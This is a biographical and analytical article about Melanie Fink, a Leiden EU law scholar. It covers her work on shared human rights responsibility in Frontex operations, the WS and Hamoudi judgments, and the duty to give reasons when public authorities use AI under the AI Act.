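# Melanie Fink: EU law scholar at Leiden University

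## Legal training, doctorate and the book on Frontex, 2010–2018

Melanie Fink is a scholar of European Union law and Associate Professor of European Law at the Europa Institute of Leiden University in the Netherlands. Much of her work deals with situations where several public authorities, often from different countries, act together and someone's rights are infringed, but it is unclear which authority is responsible. She became known for a study of the EU border agency Frontex, and since 2021 she has also written about public authorities that use artificial intelligence.

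Fink received her law degree (Mag.iur., the Austrian master's) from the University of Vienna in 2010 and lectured there in the Department for European, International and Comparative Law, according to her Leiden University staff profile, *Melanie Fink*. She began her doctoral research in that department and continued it at Leiden and, as a visiting fellow, at the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law in Cambridge. A DOC fellowship from the Austrian Academy of Sciences and a Marietta Blau grant from the Austrian agency for academic mobility funded the research. In her thesis, *Frontex and human rights*, Fink (2017) credited the two grants with letting her work on it full-time and move between universities. Leiden and Vienna ran the doctorate jointly, with Rick Lawson and Jorrit Rijpma supervising from Leiden and Manfred Nowak and Stephan Wittich from Vienna. She defended the thesis on 13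 December 2017.

By then she had been publishing on Frontex for five years. Leiden University lists her 2012 article on the "working arrangements" that the agency signs with border authorities outside the EU, and her March 2016 blog post, "Salami Slicing Human Rights Accountability", on the danger that a reformed agency would inherit the old one's defects. After defending her thesis, she stayed at the Europa Institute as a postdoctoral researcher. The thesis became a book with Oxford University Press, which Leiden University announced in *Frontex and Human Rights* in December 2018.

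### How a joint operation works

The states of the Schengen area have abolished checks at the borders between them, but each still guards its own stretch of the outer border, a burden that geography makes very unequal. The EU set up Frontex in 2004 to coordinate and support the national border guards, and the agency started work in Warsaw in October 2005. The EU expanded its powers in 2007 and 2011. In 2016, during the refugee crisis, a new regulation expanded them again and gave the agency more money, more staff and a new official name, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency. Triton, its largest operation until then, took place off Italy and had a budget of close to €40 million in 2015.

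In a joint operation, the host state receives help at its border or with returning people who have no right to stay. Participating states lend officers and equipment, and Frontex funds, plans, coordinates and monitors the operation. As Fink put it, a migrant at the border of State A may therefore meet a guard from State B who is using equipment from State C in an operation that Frontex funds.

Her argument depends on who gives orders to the officers on loan. The 2016 regulation gives only the host state the power to instruct them, but the working details are in each operation's Operational Plan, which the agency does not publish. To find out who gave the orders, Fink obtained documents through access requests, interviewed officials in Warsaw and visited the coordination centre for Triton at the Pratica di Mare military airbase. Her material predated the 2016 regulation, though she judged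 that the rules on joint operations had not changed much.

She found that most of the people who check papers, patrol or make arrests are either local staff of the host state or "team members", officers whom other states contribute to a common pool. Team members can carry weapons and, in some circumstances, use force. Frontex's own staff could do neither at the time; they coordinated, mostly from offices. Legally, the officers who stopped boats were almost never Frontex officers, though they were popularly seen that way.

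A Joint Coordination Board, led by a host-state officer, runs each operation from the host state. It meets daily to review the last 24 hours and decide, largely by consensus, what to do in the next 24. A host-state official then passes the decisions to the team leaders, who are also host-state officers and instruct their teams.

The procedure is different for ships and aircraft. A state that lends such a "large asset" sends a National Official to the Board, which must consult that official before deciding anything about the asset. The official has no formal veto, but Fink reported that in practice nothing happens to the ship without his or her consent. Instructions also go through a separate chain, from the National Official to a commanding officer of the same state, and then to the crew.

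### Two bodies of rights and no common court

Two sets of human rights rules apply here. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a treaty between states, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. All EU member states are parties to the ECHR, but the EU is not, so nobody can bring a case against Frontex before that court. The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's own list of rights. It binds EU bodies, including Frontex, in everything they do, and it binds member states when they implement EU law, which includes controlling the external border.

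The two regimes also set different conditions for liability. A state is responsible under the ECHR if the conduct counts as its own and breaches the Convention. For a victim to claim damages under the Charter, the breach must also concern a rule that gives rights to individuals, have caused the harm, and be "sufficiently serious". Fink's rule of thumb for the last condition was that an authority that broke the law must pay damages only if its reading of the law was unreasonable. She thought that some violations, such as those of the ban on torture, might be sufficiently serious simply because of the kind of right at stake, but the case law was too inconsistent for her to be sure.

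Victims must also work out where to sue. Damages claims against Frontex go to the EU courts in Luxembourg. Claims against a state under EU law go to that state's own courts, which can put questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. A complaint under the ECHR goes to Strasbourg, once the victim has tried the national courts. No court can hear the host state, a participating state and Frontex together and decide how much each contributed.

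Fink identified another problem with parallel proceedings. The EU courts may suspend the case against Frontex until the national courts have ruled, and nothing guarantees that they will resume it if one of the states has paid compensation in the meantime. Frontex would then be liable only as a fallback because of how the proceedings unfolded, even though no substantive rule makes its liability secondary. Frontex had opened its own complaints procedure in October 2016, but its Fundamental Rights Officer could decide only whether a complaint was admissible. The agency's director or a national authority decided the merits, depending on whose officer was accused. Fink recommended a single forum outside Frontex with power to make binding decisions, ideally the EU courts.

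### Who answers for an officer on loan

*Frontex and Human Rights Responsibility* (2017), a Leiden University news item on Fink's defence, quotes Rick Lawson as saying that when a boat sinks, "all involved parties start pointing fingers". Fink worried that this benefits them. If nobody can say who is responsible, each authority has less reason to act properly, and the victim does not know whom to sue.

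Fink first distinguishes *primary responsibility*, for committing a violation, from *associated responsibility*, for assisting or failing to prevent someone else's violation. Several authorities can be responsible for the same incident on different grounds, and each ground has its own test.

Primary responsibility under the ECHR depends on whose conduct it was. To determine this, Fink used two sets of rules from the UN's International Law Commission, the 2001 articles on state responsibility and the 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. By default, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials. Article 6 of the 2001 rules makes an exception for officials on loan to another state, but only if the borrowing state has full and exclusive legal authority over them. Their acts are then attributed to the borrowing state alone. Article 7 of the 2011 rules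 covers officials on loan to an international organisation and uses a different test, "effective control", which means factual control over the particular act and need not be exclusive.

In Fink's view, ordinary team members meet the Article 6 test because the host state instructs them and the other members of the Board have no right to interfere. The host state is therefore responsible for what they do. Crews of ships and aircraft do not meet the test, because their home state keeps some of the authority over them. The exception therefore does not apply, and under the default rule the home state alone bears primary responsibility for its crew.

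Frontex fails the Article 7 test because it cannot give operational orders to anyone on the ground. This matters even though the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over the EU, because if the officers' conduct were attributed to the EU, the states might escape primary responsibility too. For the same reason, the EU's joining the ECHR would not by itself make these violations attributable to Frontex, but the EU could then face claims for failing to prevent them.

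EU law has no counterpart to these articles. Fink complained that the Luxembourg courts decide such cases ad hoc, without saying whether they are applying a rule about attribution, causation or something else. So she collected judgments from unrelated policy areas in which both the EU and a member state had contributed to the damage, sorted them by type, and looked for what explained the outcomes. She concluded that liability follows legal decision-making power. An authority that was legally free to act lawfully but chose not to is liable, even if it had less choice in practice. The judgments did not require that power to be exclusive. Frontex has influence but very little legal power over the officers, so it is primarily liable only for its own coordinating staff and for violations built into the Operational Plan, which it adopts together with the host state.

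The weakest part of this is her assumption that the same principle would hold when liability is divided between two member states, which she acknowledged was an extrapolation. All her cases concern liability divided between the EU and a member state, and the Court had not yet ruled on how to divide it between two member states.

The distinction between team members and ships also looks weak given how much depends on it. Fink discounts the Board's habit of consensus for team members because the host state has the legal lead, yet for ships she gives weight to consent that exists only in practice. The distinction rests on the right to be consulted and the separate chain of command, and anyone who thinks those fall short of legal authority would place the ship under the host state too. Not all ships fit the scheme either. In April 2017 Frontex deployed a vessel with a multinational crew for the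 first time, a Finnish contribution with officers from seven other states, and Fink wrote that it was not yet clear how the rules would apply to it.

An authority bears associated responsibility only if it has broken a duty of its own, so having helped is not enough. Fink identified three possible duties: to protect people from violations by others, to supervise, and, under international law, not to knowingly aid another state's wrongful act. The first two arise, roughly, when an authority knew or should have known of the danger and had some means to act. They require reasonable effort, not a particular result. Frontex's duty to supervise comes from EU law, which requires the agency to ensure that the states in an operation respect fundamental rights.

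### The vessel that turns a boat back

She tested all of this on a hypothetical case. State A hosts an operation at sea, which Frontex finances and coordinates. The crew of a vessel from State B spots a boat full of migrants. The boat refuses to stop, even after warning shots, so a crew member shoots out its engine. The crew then tows the boat into the waters of a country outside the EU and hands the migrants over to the authorities there. This violates the ban on *refoulement*, which forbids sending people to a place where they face especially serious maltreatment, and the ban on collective expulsion.

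Under the ECHR, the crew's conduct is attributable to State B because State A's authority over the ship was not exclusive. B alone therefore bears primary responsibility. But A led the Board that chose this course of action and could have prevented it by refusing to agree. A breached its duty to protect, so it bears associated responsibility. Frontex cannot be held responsible under the Convention.

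Under EU law, A and B both had legal power over the vessel, so they shared liability. Frontex did not command the ship, but it had a seat on the Board and so knew in advance what would happen. According to Fink, it could have told the states that the decision broke the Operational Plan and EU fundamental rights law, then withdrawn its funding, then suspended or ended the operation. If it took none of the reasonable steps available, it is liable alongside the states.

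| | Under the ECHR | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| State A (host) | Associated: it failed to prevent the violation | Primary, jointly with B |
| State B (vessel) | Primary, alone | Primary, jointly with A |
| Frontex | None: the EU is not a party | Associated, if it did not take all reasonable measures |

The answers differ because the two regimes treat shared control differently. Under international law, an official's conduct is attributed to another state only if that state has exclusive authority, so when authority is shared the conduct remains attributed to the original state. Under EU law, on her reading, the test is who could decide, and two authorities can meet it at once. The difference matters less to the victim than it might seem, since both states are responsible either way. It would matter more if a court rejected the associated claim against A, for instance because A had objected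 on the Board.

The Leiden University news item has a fuller version of the story, in which a vessel from State C and a helicopter from State D supervise the incident and both states are present at the discussion. Under Fink's general findings, these states would often be responsible too. She concluded that states that lend large assets will regularly be responsible for failing to object, because they sit on the Board, know what is happening and are able to object.

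Another of Fink's examples involves a single officer instead of a ship, and the result is very different. An officer whom State C has lent to a land patrol uses excessive force on a migrant, and only the host state is responsible. State C is not responsible because it has handed over the power to instruct the officer. Nor is Frontex, because its staff are in an office and would hear of the incident too late to prevent it, though Fink added that repeated violence by the same officer might change that.

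### The reception of the book, and its date

Giulia Raimondo, then a doctoral researcher in Geneva, reviewed the book together with two others on European border control. Raimondo (2018), in *Responsabilité internationale et gestion intégrée des frontières européennes*, noted that Roberta Mungianu's 2016 book had already concluded, as Fink did, that Frontex is not directly responsible for what national border guards do when it lacks effective control over them. Because two separate analyses agree on this, it is one of the firmer points in the argument. In Raimondo's account, Fink added the detailed chain of command, the position of the participating states, and the whole subject of damages under EU law, which Mungianu had left aside. Raimondo also pointed out that knowing the right defendant is not enough for victims, who carry a heavy burden of proof and still have to find the competent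 court.

The book describes Frontex under the 2016 regulation. A 2019 reform gave the agency a standing corps that includes the agency's own officers with executive powers, so the book's finding that Frontex commands nobody on the ground needs to be re-examined for those officers. Fink had anticipated the difficulty in general terms, writing that if the agency's powers kept growing, it would make a crucial difference whether it gained factual control, legal control or both, because the test is factual control under international law and legal control under EU law.

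### Contributions below every threshold

In her analysis, some participants bear no responsibility. The clearest case is a state that sends officers but no ship or aircraft. It is not primarily responsible, because its officers act for the host. It also has no duty under the ECHR to protect the victims, since Article 1 limits a state's duties to people within its jurisdiction, and people at another state's border are usually outside it. EU law does impose such a duty, but a failure to act on it will rarely be "sufficiently serious". The state's only realistic option may be to withdraw its officers, but the Frontex regulation obliges it to make them available.

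Fink illustrated this with the example of a reception centre where the host state has run out of money for food, but officers of State C still help take migrants there. The ECHR does not cover State C's conduct, and EU law would do so only in exceptional circumstances. Frontex is more likely to be held responsible because it has an office in the area, knows the conditions, and could have moved or stopped the operation.

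Her remedy under the ECHR was the rule against aiding another state's wrongful act, Article 16 of the 2001 articles. Under this rule, a helping state is responsible if it knew what it was contributing to and was itself bound by the obligation that the other state broke, whether or not the victim was within its jurisdiction. The Strasbourg court does not generally hold states responsible on this basis, so the proposal would require it to change its approach. She considered this more feasible than generally extending the Convention's reach abroad. Raimondo liked the idea and thought it could apply even to a state with a negligible part in an operation, provided that the state knew of the risk and could have prevented the violation. Fink was more cautious, arguing that a state that lends only minor equipment will usually have neither that knowledge nor the means to prevent the violation.

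EU law has its own gap, which can arise even when every authority involved did something substantial. Suppose an EU body gives a member state non-binding advice, the state follows it, and the result is unlawful. The state may escape liability because acting on official advice makes its breach less serious. The EU body may also escape liability because the advice left the decision to the state, whose choice breaks the causal link to the damage. Fink admitted that the example is extreme, but she traced it to the ordinary practice in both legal systems of assessing each actor separately, with little regard for the fact that they acted together. She asked the Court of Justice to stop treating a second authority's involvement, as a rule, either as an excuse for the first or as a break in the chain of causation.

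## Redress against the EU and the Frontex court cases, 2019–2026

After her book on who is responsible for violations, Fink turned to how victims could obtain compensation from the EU for its part in them. She was a postdoctoral researcher at the Europa Institute in March 2020 and an assistant professor there by May 2021. From 2021 to 2025 she also held an APART-GSK fellowship, a research grant from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, at Central European University in Austria. Her profile at Católica's law school in Lisbon lists her as a fellow there in 2023–2024.

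She is also a member of the Meijers Committee, a standing group of experts on migration, refugee and criminal law. In April 2021 the committee published a note on alleged pushbacks and Frontex's responsibility for them. In a pushback, border guards force people back across a border without examining their claims. Leiden University (2021) reported that Fink and Jorrit Rijpma, one of her former thesis supervisors, contributed to the note. Rijpma also spoke to the European Parliament's working group on Frontex.

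### Why the action for damages

Fink (2020), in *The Action for Damages as a Fundamental Rights Remedy*, examined which courts can hear complaints against Frontex. As her book had explained, only the EU courts can. The General Court hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. An action for annulment works only against legally binding acts, not against what Fink called "factual conduct", such as physically turning people back at a border. Often the only way to challenge such conduct is an action for damages, a claim for compensation under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

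Individuals can bring this action themselves, and an independent court makes a binding award. Fink also valued the proceedings themselves, because they can force an authority to justify what it did. But claimants had mostly used the action to recover economic losses, and the Court had not adapted the action's conditions to fundamental rights.

The conditions were still a sufficiently serious breach, damage, and a direct causal link between the two, as in her book. A breach is sufficiently serious if the authority "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion. Judges look at how much discretion the authority had, how clear the law was, and how blameworthy the mistake was.

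The General Court's judgments conflicted on whether every violation of fundamental rights was serious enough for damages. Some held that it was, because authorities have no discretion to violate rights. In *Sison* (2011), the Council of the EU had unlawfully frozen Mr Sison's assets as an anti-terrorism measure, but the court refused damages because the rules were unclear. It added that even if the freeze had also violated his fundamental rights, that violation would not have been serious enough either.

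Fink proposed that every violation of a fundamental right should count as sufficiently serious. The threshold is meant to leave authorities room to act in the public interest, and in her view fundamental rights law already does that. A court that finds a restriction of the right to property disproportionate, for example, has already weighed the public interest against the individual's, so it doesn't need to do so again at the liability stage.

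She also argued that fundamental rights law protects victims regardless of the authority's state of mind. On this view, the violation is itself the damage, and victims should have to prove further damage and causation only when they claim for material loss. This would be a much bigger change, because it would remove two of the three conditions in many cases.

Her argument from Article 47 of the Charter, the right to an effective remedy, is narrower and harder to answer. The court in *Sison* had said that neither the Charter nor the ECHR rules out a threshold of seriousness. Fink accepted this as a general rule, but argued that Article 47 requires the Court to lower the threshold where the action for damages is the only remedy available. The argument would no longer apply if the EU created another effective remedy. Fink wanted one and suggested an EU-wide complaints procedure for fundamental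 rights, but she wrote that the action for damages had the major advantage of already existing.

### Omissions and advice

Complaints about Frontex mostly concern what it failed to prevent. Fink pointed out that the EU courts' tests for seriousness and causation are much the same as the European Court of Human Rights' test for the duty to protect. Both consider what the authority should have known and what it could reasonably have done. A victim who has shown that Frontex failed to take reasonable measures should therefore not have to meet a further threshold.

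Fink thought Frontex would rarely be able to claim it did not know about violations, since it always has a staff member present and everyone in a joint operation has to report incidents. She admitted that the reporting did not always work. A European anti-torture committee had found serious violations during a return operation from Munich to Kabul that were apparently never reported to the agency through its own channels. She argued that Frontex should still have known about them, because it has a duty to monitor its operations.

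Frontex can also contribute to a violation by giving bad advice. Fink's 2019 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, "EU Liability for Contributions to Member States' Breaches of EU Law", dealt with this kind of indirect involvement. The rule in her book is that liability follows legal power, so mere advice does not make the EU liable for a state's conduct, though Fink noted that a few judgments seemed to leave room for liability when advice is binding in practice. In 2020 she suggested a departure from this rule. Frontex has expertise, information and the power to withdraw money, so national officers may find its advice hard to ignore. If they have no real choice, she wrote, the Court could borrow the international-law test of effective control and hold Frontex liable, possibly together with the state.

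Cases involving the officers Frontex has employed directly since the 2019 reform are simpler. If one of them mistreats a migrant, the agency is clearly responsible, and any dispute is likely to be about how serious the breach was.

### A family's return to Türkiye

The first case to test Frontex's liability for such violations was *WS and Others v Frontex*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025), a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. Five days later, at a reception centre, they said they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October a return operation coordinated by Frontex took them to Türkiye. They later moved to Erbil in Iraq, saying they feared the Turkish authorities would return them to Syria. They maintained that Greece had never issued a return decision, the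 written order that EU law requires before a state can remove someone in such an operation.

The family complained to Frontex in January 2017. The Greek police investigated but refused to share their report, and Frontex closed the file in October 2020. The family sued the agency in September 2021, claiming €96,212.55 for material and €40,000 for non-material damage. They had also brought a case against Greece in Strasbourg, which Greece settled in 2023 by agreeing to pay them €75,000 plus costs. They had to go to two courts over the same flight, the problem Fink had described in her book.

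On 6 September 2023 the General Court dismissed the claim against Frontex for lack of a causal link, without deciding whether the agency had done anything wrong. Its reasoning has some force. EU law leaves decisions on asylum and return to the member states, and the Frontex regulation forbids the agency to examine the merits of a return decision. If the family should have stayed in Greece, the mistake lay in decisions that Frontex could neither take nor correct. The EU is liable only if its conduct was the "determining cause" of the damage, and technical support for a flight does not obviously meet that test. The regulation also makes the host state liable for damage caused by the officers deployed there. The General Court attributed the family's costs after the flight to the family's own choices, first not to follow the instructions on their Turkish travel permit and then to leave for Iraq.

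On appeal, Frontex added that it must be able to assume a member state's list of returnees is correct unless there are objective signs of a mistake, because the agency and the member states have a duty of sincere cooperation. It also argued that the Charter could not give it powers that the legislature had withheld. Finally, it argued that the EU courts could not find it jointly liable with Greece without first establishing Greece's liability under Greek law, which they have no jurisdiction to do.

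Fink and Rijpma (2023), in *Responsibility in Joint Returns after WS and Others v Frontex*, agreed with the General Court that Frontex could not be responsible for an unlawful return decision. But they argued that the court had treated the decision and the operation that carries it out as one, and so overlooked Frontex's own duties in the operation. Coordinating joint returns is one of the agency's core tasks, and the regulation required it to ensure respect for fundamental rights "during the entire return operation".

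They also suspected that the General Court was looking for an exclusive cause. Because Frontex coordinates what states do, any wrongdoing by the agency will usually accompany wrongdoing by a state. If the state's part rules out Frontex's liability, the agency will hardly ever be liable. Requiring an exclusive cause would also be hard to reconcile with the joint liability of the EU and a member state, which the Court had recognised as early as 1967. Fink made similar criticisms in Dutch and Portuguese media, according to Leiden University's *Melanie Fink discusses landmark case against Frontex on the Dutch Nieuwsuur*.

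Fink and Rijpma argued that the judgment showed the EU's supposedly "complete system of remedies" did not effectively control public power in this area. Fink also edited a volume on that system, *Redressing Fundamental Rights Violations by the EU* (Cambridge University Press, 2024).

### The Advocate General's Opinion

On 12 June 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed in a non-binding Opinion that the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-679/23 P* (2025) gives her two possible readings of the judgment. The General Court may have thought that the family was challenging a return decision, when their complaint was that Frontex had not checked whether one existed. In that case, it had examined Greece's conduct to try to decide what Frontex's omission had caused. Or it may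 have thought that an agency that merely supports states cannot be liable at all. Ćapeta considered both wrong because Frontex had its own duty to verify that there was a return decision for everyone on the flight.

Ćapeta also supported joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full amount from either wrongdoer. According to Kunst (2025), in *Advocate General Ćapeta’s Opinion in WS and Others v Frontex*, she reasoned that if there was no return decision, a check by either Greece or Frontex would have kept the family off the flight, so both could be responsible for the same damage. The 2024 judgment in *Kočner v Europol* had based joint liability on an express provision in EU legislation, but Ćapeta did not read that judgment as requiring such a provision in every case.

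Laura Salzano noted a practical advantage for victims in Verfassungsblog's *We Were Just Cooperating!* (2025). They would not have to work out how much each authority contributed to an operation whose workings they cannot see. The authorities could settle their shares between themselves afterwards.

### What the Grand Chamber decided

On 18 December 2025 the Grand Chamber set aside most of the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. It reached several of the conclusions Fink had argued for, but its judgment cites no academic work, so the overlap is not evidence of her influence.

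The clearest agreement concerns Frontex's own duties. The Court of Justice held that the agency must verify that a written, enforceable return decision exists for each person a state wants to include in a joint return operation. This check does not encroach on national powers, because it does not involve examining the decision's merits. The principle of sincere cooperation does not excuse Frontex from the check either. According to the Court, that principle should encourage the agency to help states comply with fundamental rights.

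The Court rejected Frontex's argument about trust because Greece had not sent the agency a list of people with return decisions, only a list of people who had not applied for asylum. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether Frontex may presume that a list of people with return decisions is correct. Frontex could still use this defence in a case where a state has supplied such a list.

The Court also agreed with Fink that a state's responsibility does not exclude Frontex's. It confirmed that the host state is liable for damage caused by the officers deployed on its territory, since they act on its instructions. But Frontex draws up the operational plan, monitors how the states carry it out and can give the host state its views on the instructions. If Frontex neglected these duties, it may have contributed to violations during the flight. In her book, Fink calls this kind of responsibility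 "associated responsibility".

She had less success on causation. The Court kept the requirement of a determining cause and warned that a failure to verify would not automatically establish the causal link. It also allowed the General Court to examine causation before deciding whether Frontex had acted unlawfully. Catharina Ziebritzki pointed out in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this means assessing what an action caused before defining the action. The Court's approach also conflicts with Fink's proposal to stop requiring separate proof of damage and causation when victims claim only for the violation itself.

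The Court was more generous about the family's decisions after the flight. It held that judges can expect experienced businesses to behave rationally but cannot apply the same standard to a vulnerable family that has fled its country. If moving to Iraq was a reasonable response in the circumstances, the move does not necessarily break the causal link, even if the family had other options. The Court also rejected the General Court's rule that paying a lawyer for a complaint to Frontex is always the complainant's own choice.

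The Court has not ruled on Fink's main proposal, a lower liability threshold for fundamental rights violations. It repeated the usual requirement of a sufficiently serious breach and made no exception for fundamental rights, but the General Court had not examined that condition, so the Court had no finding on it to review. The family may not need the lower threshold. Fink predicted in 2020 that violations of the ban on *refoulement* would probably be serious enough under the existing test, and an agency has little discretion over whether to check that a document exists. Frontex could reply that in 2016 no court had yet spelled out this duty.

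The Court also left joint and several liability open, because the family had initially argued only that Frontex and Greece were each liable for their own wrongdoing and could not widen the claim on appeal. The Court accepted that both might be liable for their own failings, but it did not say whether the family could recover the full amount from Frontex. It also remarked that joint and several liability departs from the general principles of EU liability, which is less encouraging than Ćapeta's Opinion. The General Court may also have to decide whether the €75,000 from Greece reduces anything Frontex owes.

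### *Hamoudi* and the problem of proof

Even with favourable rules on liability, a victim has to prove what happened. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says that Greek authorities pushed him back to Türkiye in April 2020 while a Frontex surveillance plane flew overhead several times. He claimed €500,000 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), but the General Court dismissed the case because he had not proved actual damage.

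The Grand Chamber reversed that decision on the same day as its judgment in *WS*. Kunst (2026) explains the new approach in *Frontex before the EU Courts*. People who say they were victims of a pushback involving Frontex need only *prima facie* evidence that it took place and that they were there, meaning evidence that makes the claim credible at first sight. Their own statement can be enough if it is sufficiently detailed, specific and consistent. The General Court must then investigate, if necessary by ordering Frontex to hand over documents. If nothing rebuts the initial evidence, the court must treat the facts as proven.

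Ziebritzki describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, while Kunst thinks the Court did not go that far. Claimants must still provide some initial evidence, but Frontex can no longer win simply because it holds most of the records. Fink's 2020 article noted how hard it is to find out what the agency's staff did in a particular operation, but her proposals dealt mainly with the conditions for liability. For people without documents, or whose phones the authorities have confiscated, the ruling in *Hamoudi* may matter more than a lower threshold for liability would.

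It does not settle whether Frontex caused the harm. Kunst thought the family in *WS* had relatively strong prospects but expected Hamoudi to have difficulty proving the causal link. Both cases went back to the General Court. As of March 2026, no court had held Frontex liable for its involvement in pushbacks, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation*.

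## Public authorities that use AI and the duty to explain decisions, 2021–2025

To challenge a decision, a person has to argue that the authority made a mistake, which is hard to do without knowing its reasons. This problem led Fink from studying redress to studying artificial intelligence. Fink (2021) commented on the AI Act in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, less than three weeks after the European Commission proposed it. She argued that public authorities need special attention because the law requires them to explain and answer for their decisions when they exercise state power, and these safeguards weaken when officials rely on machines.

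### The duty to give reasons and the AI Act

Under EU law, public authorities must give reasons for their decisions even if no one asks. This duty comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and from Article 41 of the Charter, the right to good administration. The Court of Justice held in *Elf Aquitaine* (2011) that the reasons must allow a court to review whether the decision was lawful and give the person concerned enough information to see whether it may contain an error. Article 41 binds only EU bodies, but national authorities have a similar duty under the general principles of EU law when they apply that law.

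The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, is mainly a product safety law. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about certain others and leaves the rest unregulated. Annex III lists high-risk uses, many of them in areas of public administration such as policing, migration and welfare. The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. If a welfare office buys a program that flags suspicious claims, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

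### The 2021 comment on the draft

Fink distinguished two threats to reasoned decisions, opacity and automation bias. Some systems are so opaque that not even their designers can tell which variables produced a result, so the official using the system cannot explain it either. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. An official may then give a reason that amounts only to "because the machine said so". Even a fully transparent system does not prevent this, because an official can still follow it blindly.

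The draft Act addressed both threats, but did little for the person affected. High-risk systems had to be transparent enough for the authority to interpret their output, but the authority itself had to disclose, at most, that it was using AI. The draft relied on human oversight to counter automation bias. Fink welcomed that, but suggested that authorities might also have to tell people how they had considered other information and alternative outcomes. This would make blind reliance on AI harder to hide, although an official could still write the explanation after making the decision.

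She wanted the Act to confirm that the right to a reasoned decision applies when authorities use AI, and to set standards for how detailed the reasons must be and how systems must be designed to make such reasons possible. She did not want to leave this to litigation. She also wanted people to be able to complain to an independent body, because individuals have difficulty bringing cases before the EU courts. Few meet the conditions for an action for annulment, and an action for damages requires a sufficiently serious breach. She listed Frontex's complaints procedure among the existing examples, although her book criticises it.

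Fink also asked whether an authority could escape liability because it had relied on AI. The Court of Justice had already held that reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment may exclude liability. In those cases the other authority was the Commission. Fink thought the same reasoning might extend to AI, with serious consequences for victims, but she left the question open. The analogy is imperfect, because a victim can at least try to sue the Commission for bad advice but cannot use an action for damages against the EU to sue a private software company. In *WS*, the Grand Chamber likewise left open how far Frontex may rely on a state's list.

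### What the adopted Act provides

Article 86 of the adopted Act gives people a right to an explanation, which the Commission's draft did not include. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, remarked in 2024 that the right had entered the Act with little discussion. The article lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it further, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

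Article 86 gives people the entitlement to an explanation that Fink wanted, but not the standard she wanted for it. It does not define "clear and meaningful" or connect the explanation to the design of the system. People also have to ask for the explanation, whereas the duty to give reasons requires an authority to explain its decisions unprompted.

Simona Demková, a colleague of Fink's at the Europa Institute, doubts that deployers can explain much. In *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, published by MediaLaws, she gives the example of an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's screening system for visa-free travellers. The officer could probably satisfy Article 86 by reporting the search and a manual check of the result. But neither the traveller nor the officer would know whether the algorithm had discriminated. Only the provider, in this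 case Frontex, might know, and Article 86 places no duty on providers.

Fink's demand for a complaints route was less successful. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not guarantee the complainant a ruling on the decision that affected them. Some unlawful decisions also involve no infringement of the Act, since a system can meet all the requirements and still contribute to a wrong result. The legislature's explanation, in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". In her work on redress, Fink disputes this for EU bodies.

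### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

In *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), Fink and Michèle Finck, a legal scholar at the University of Tübingen, examined how the duty to give reasons works when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions. They considered the duty a useful starting point that leaves several aspects unclear, and found that neither the draft AI Act nor the data protection rules for EU institutions filled the gaps.

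The main gap in the draft Act, which Fink had described a year earlier, was that the authority received information about the system but the person affected did not. Data protection law's special rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing, while authorities mostly use AI to prepare decisions that an official then takes, as Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based Automation* describes. In 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether data protection law contained a right to an explanation.

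An opposing view in administrative law is that no gap exists, because the standards for human decisions are sufficient. When a caseworker refuses a benefit, the law requires the relevant facts, the legal rule and the connection between them, but not an account of what happened in the caseworker's brain. On this view, the inner workings of an algorithm are equally irrelevant. The authority must justify the decision in ordinary language and remains fully responsible for it, however it was made. Developers should therefore build systems that can meet the existing standard, instead of lawmakers designing a new one around the systems.

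That is convincing for a program that drafts decisions by applying a legal test to known facts, but less so for predictions. If a system rates an asylum seeker as a risk to public order, the rating replaces the facts, and an official who does not know what it is based on has no facts to apply the legal rule to. Automation bias is a further difficulty, because an official can write a legally flawless justification for a result they accepted only because the system produced it.

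Galetta and Hofmann, professors in Milan and Luxembourg, take a position in between. They argue that the existing principles can govern automated decisions, but only if legislation specifies in some detail what a system can do and the reasons for a decision cover the information and data behind it. The second condition is close to the standard Fink wanted, but Galetta and Hofmann derive it from principles that already apply.

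### Court rulings since 2025

The Court of Justice settled part of the argument about data protection law on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, says the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used. The word "actually" matters for automation bias because it rules out a plausible justification written afterwards.

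Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a data protection authority or court must weigh that interest case by case, and national law cannot categorically exclude access. Germany's highest civil court took a similar position in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the credit agency SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data.

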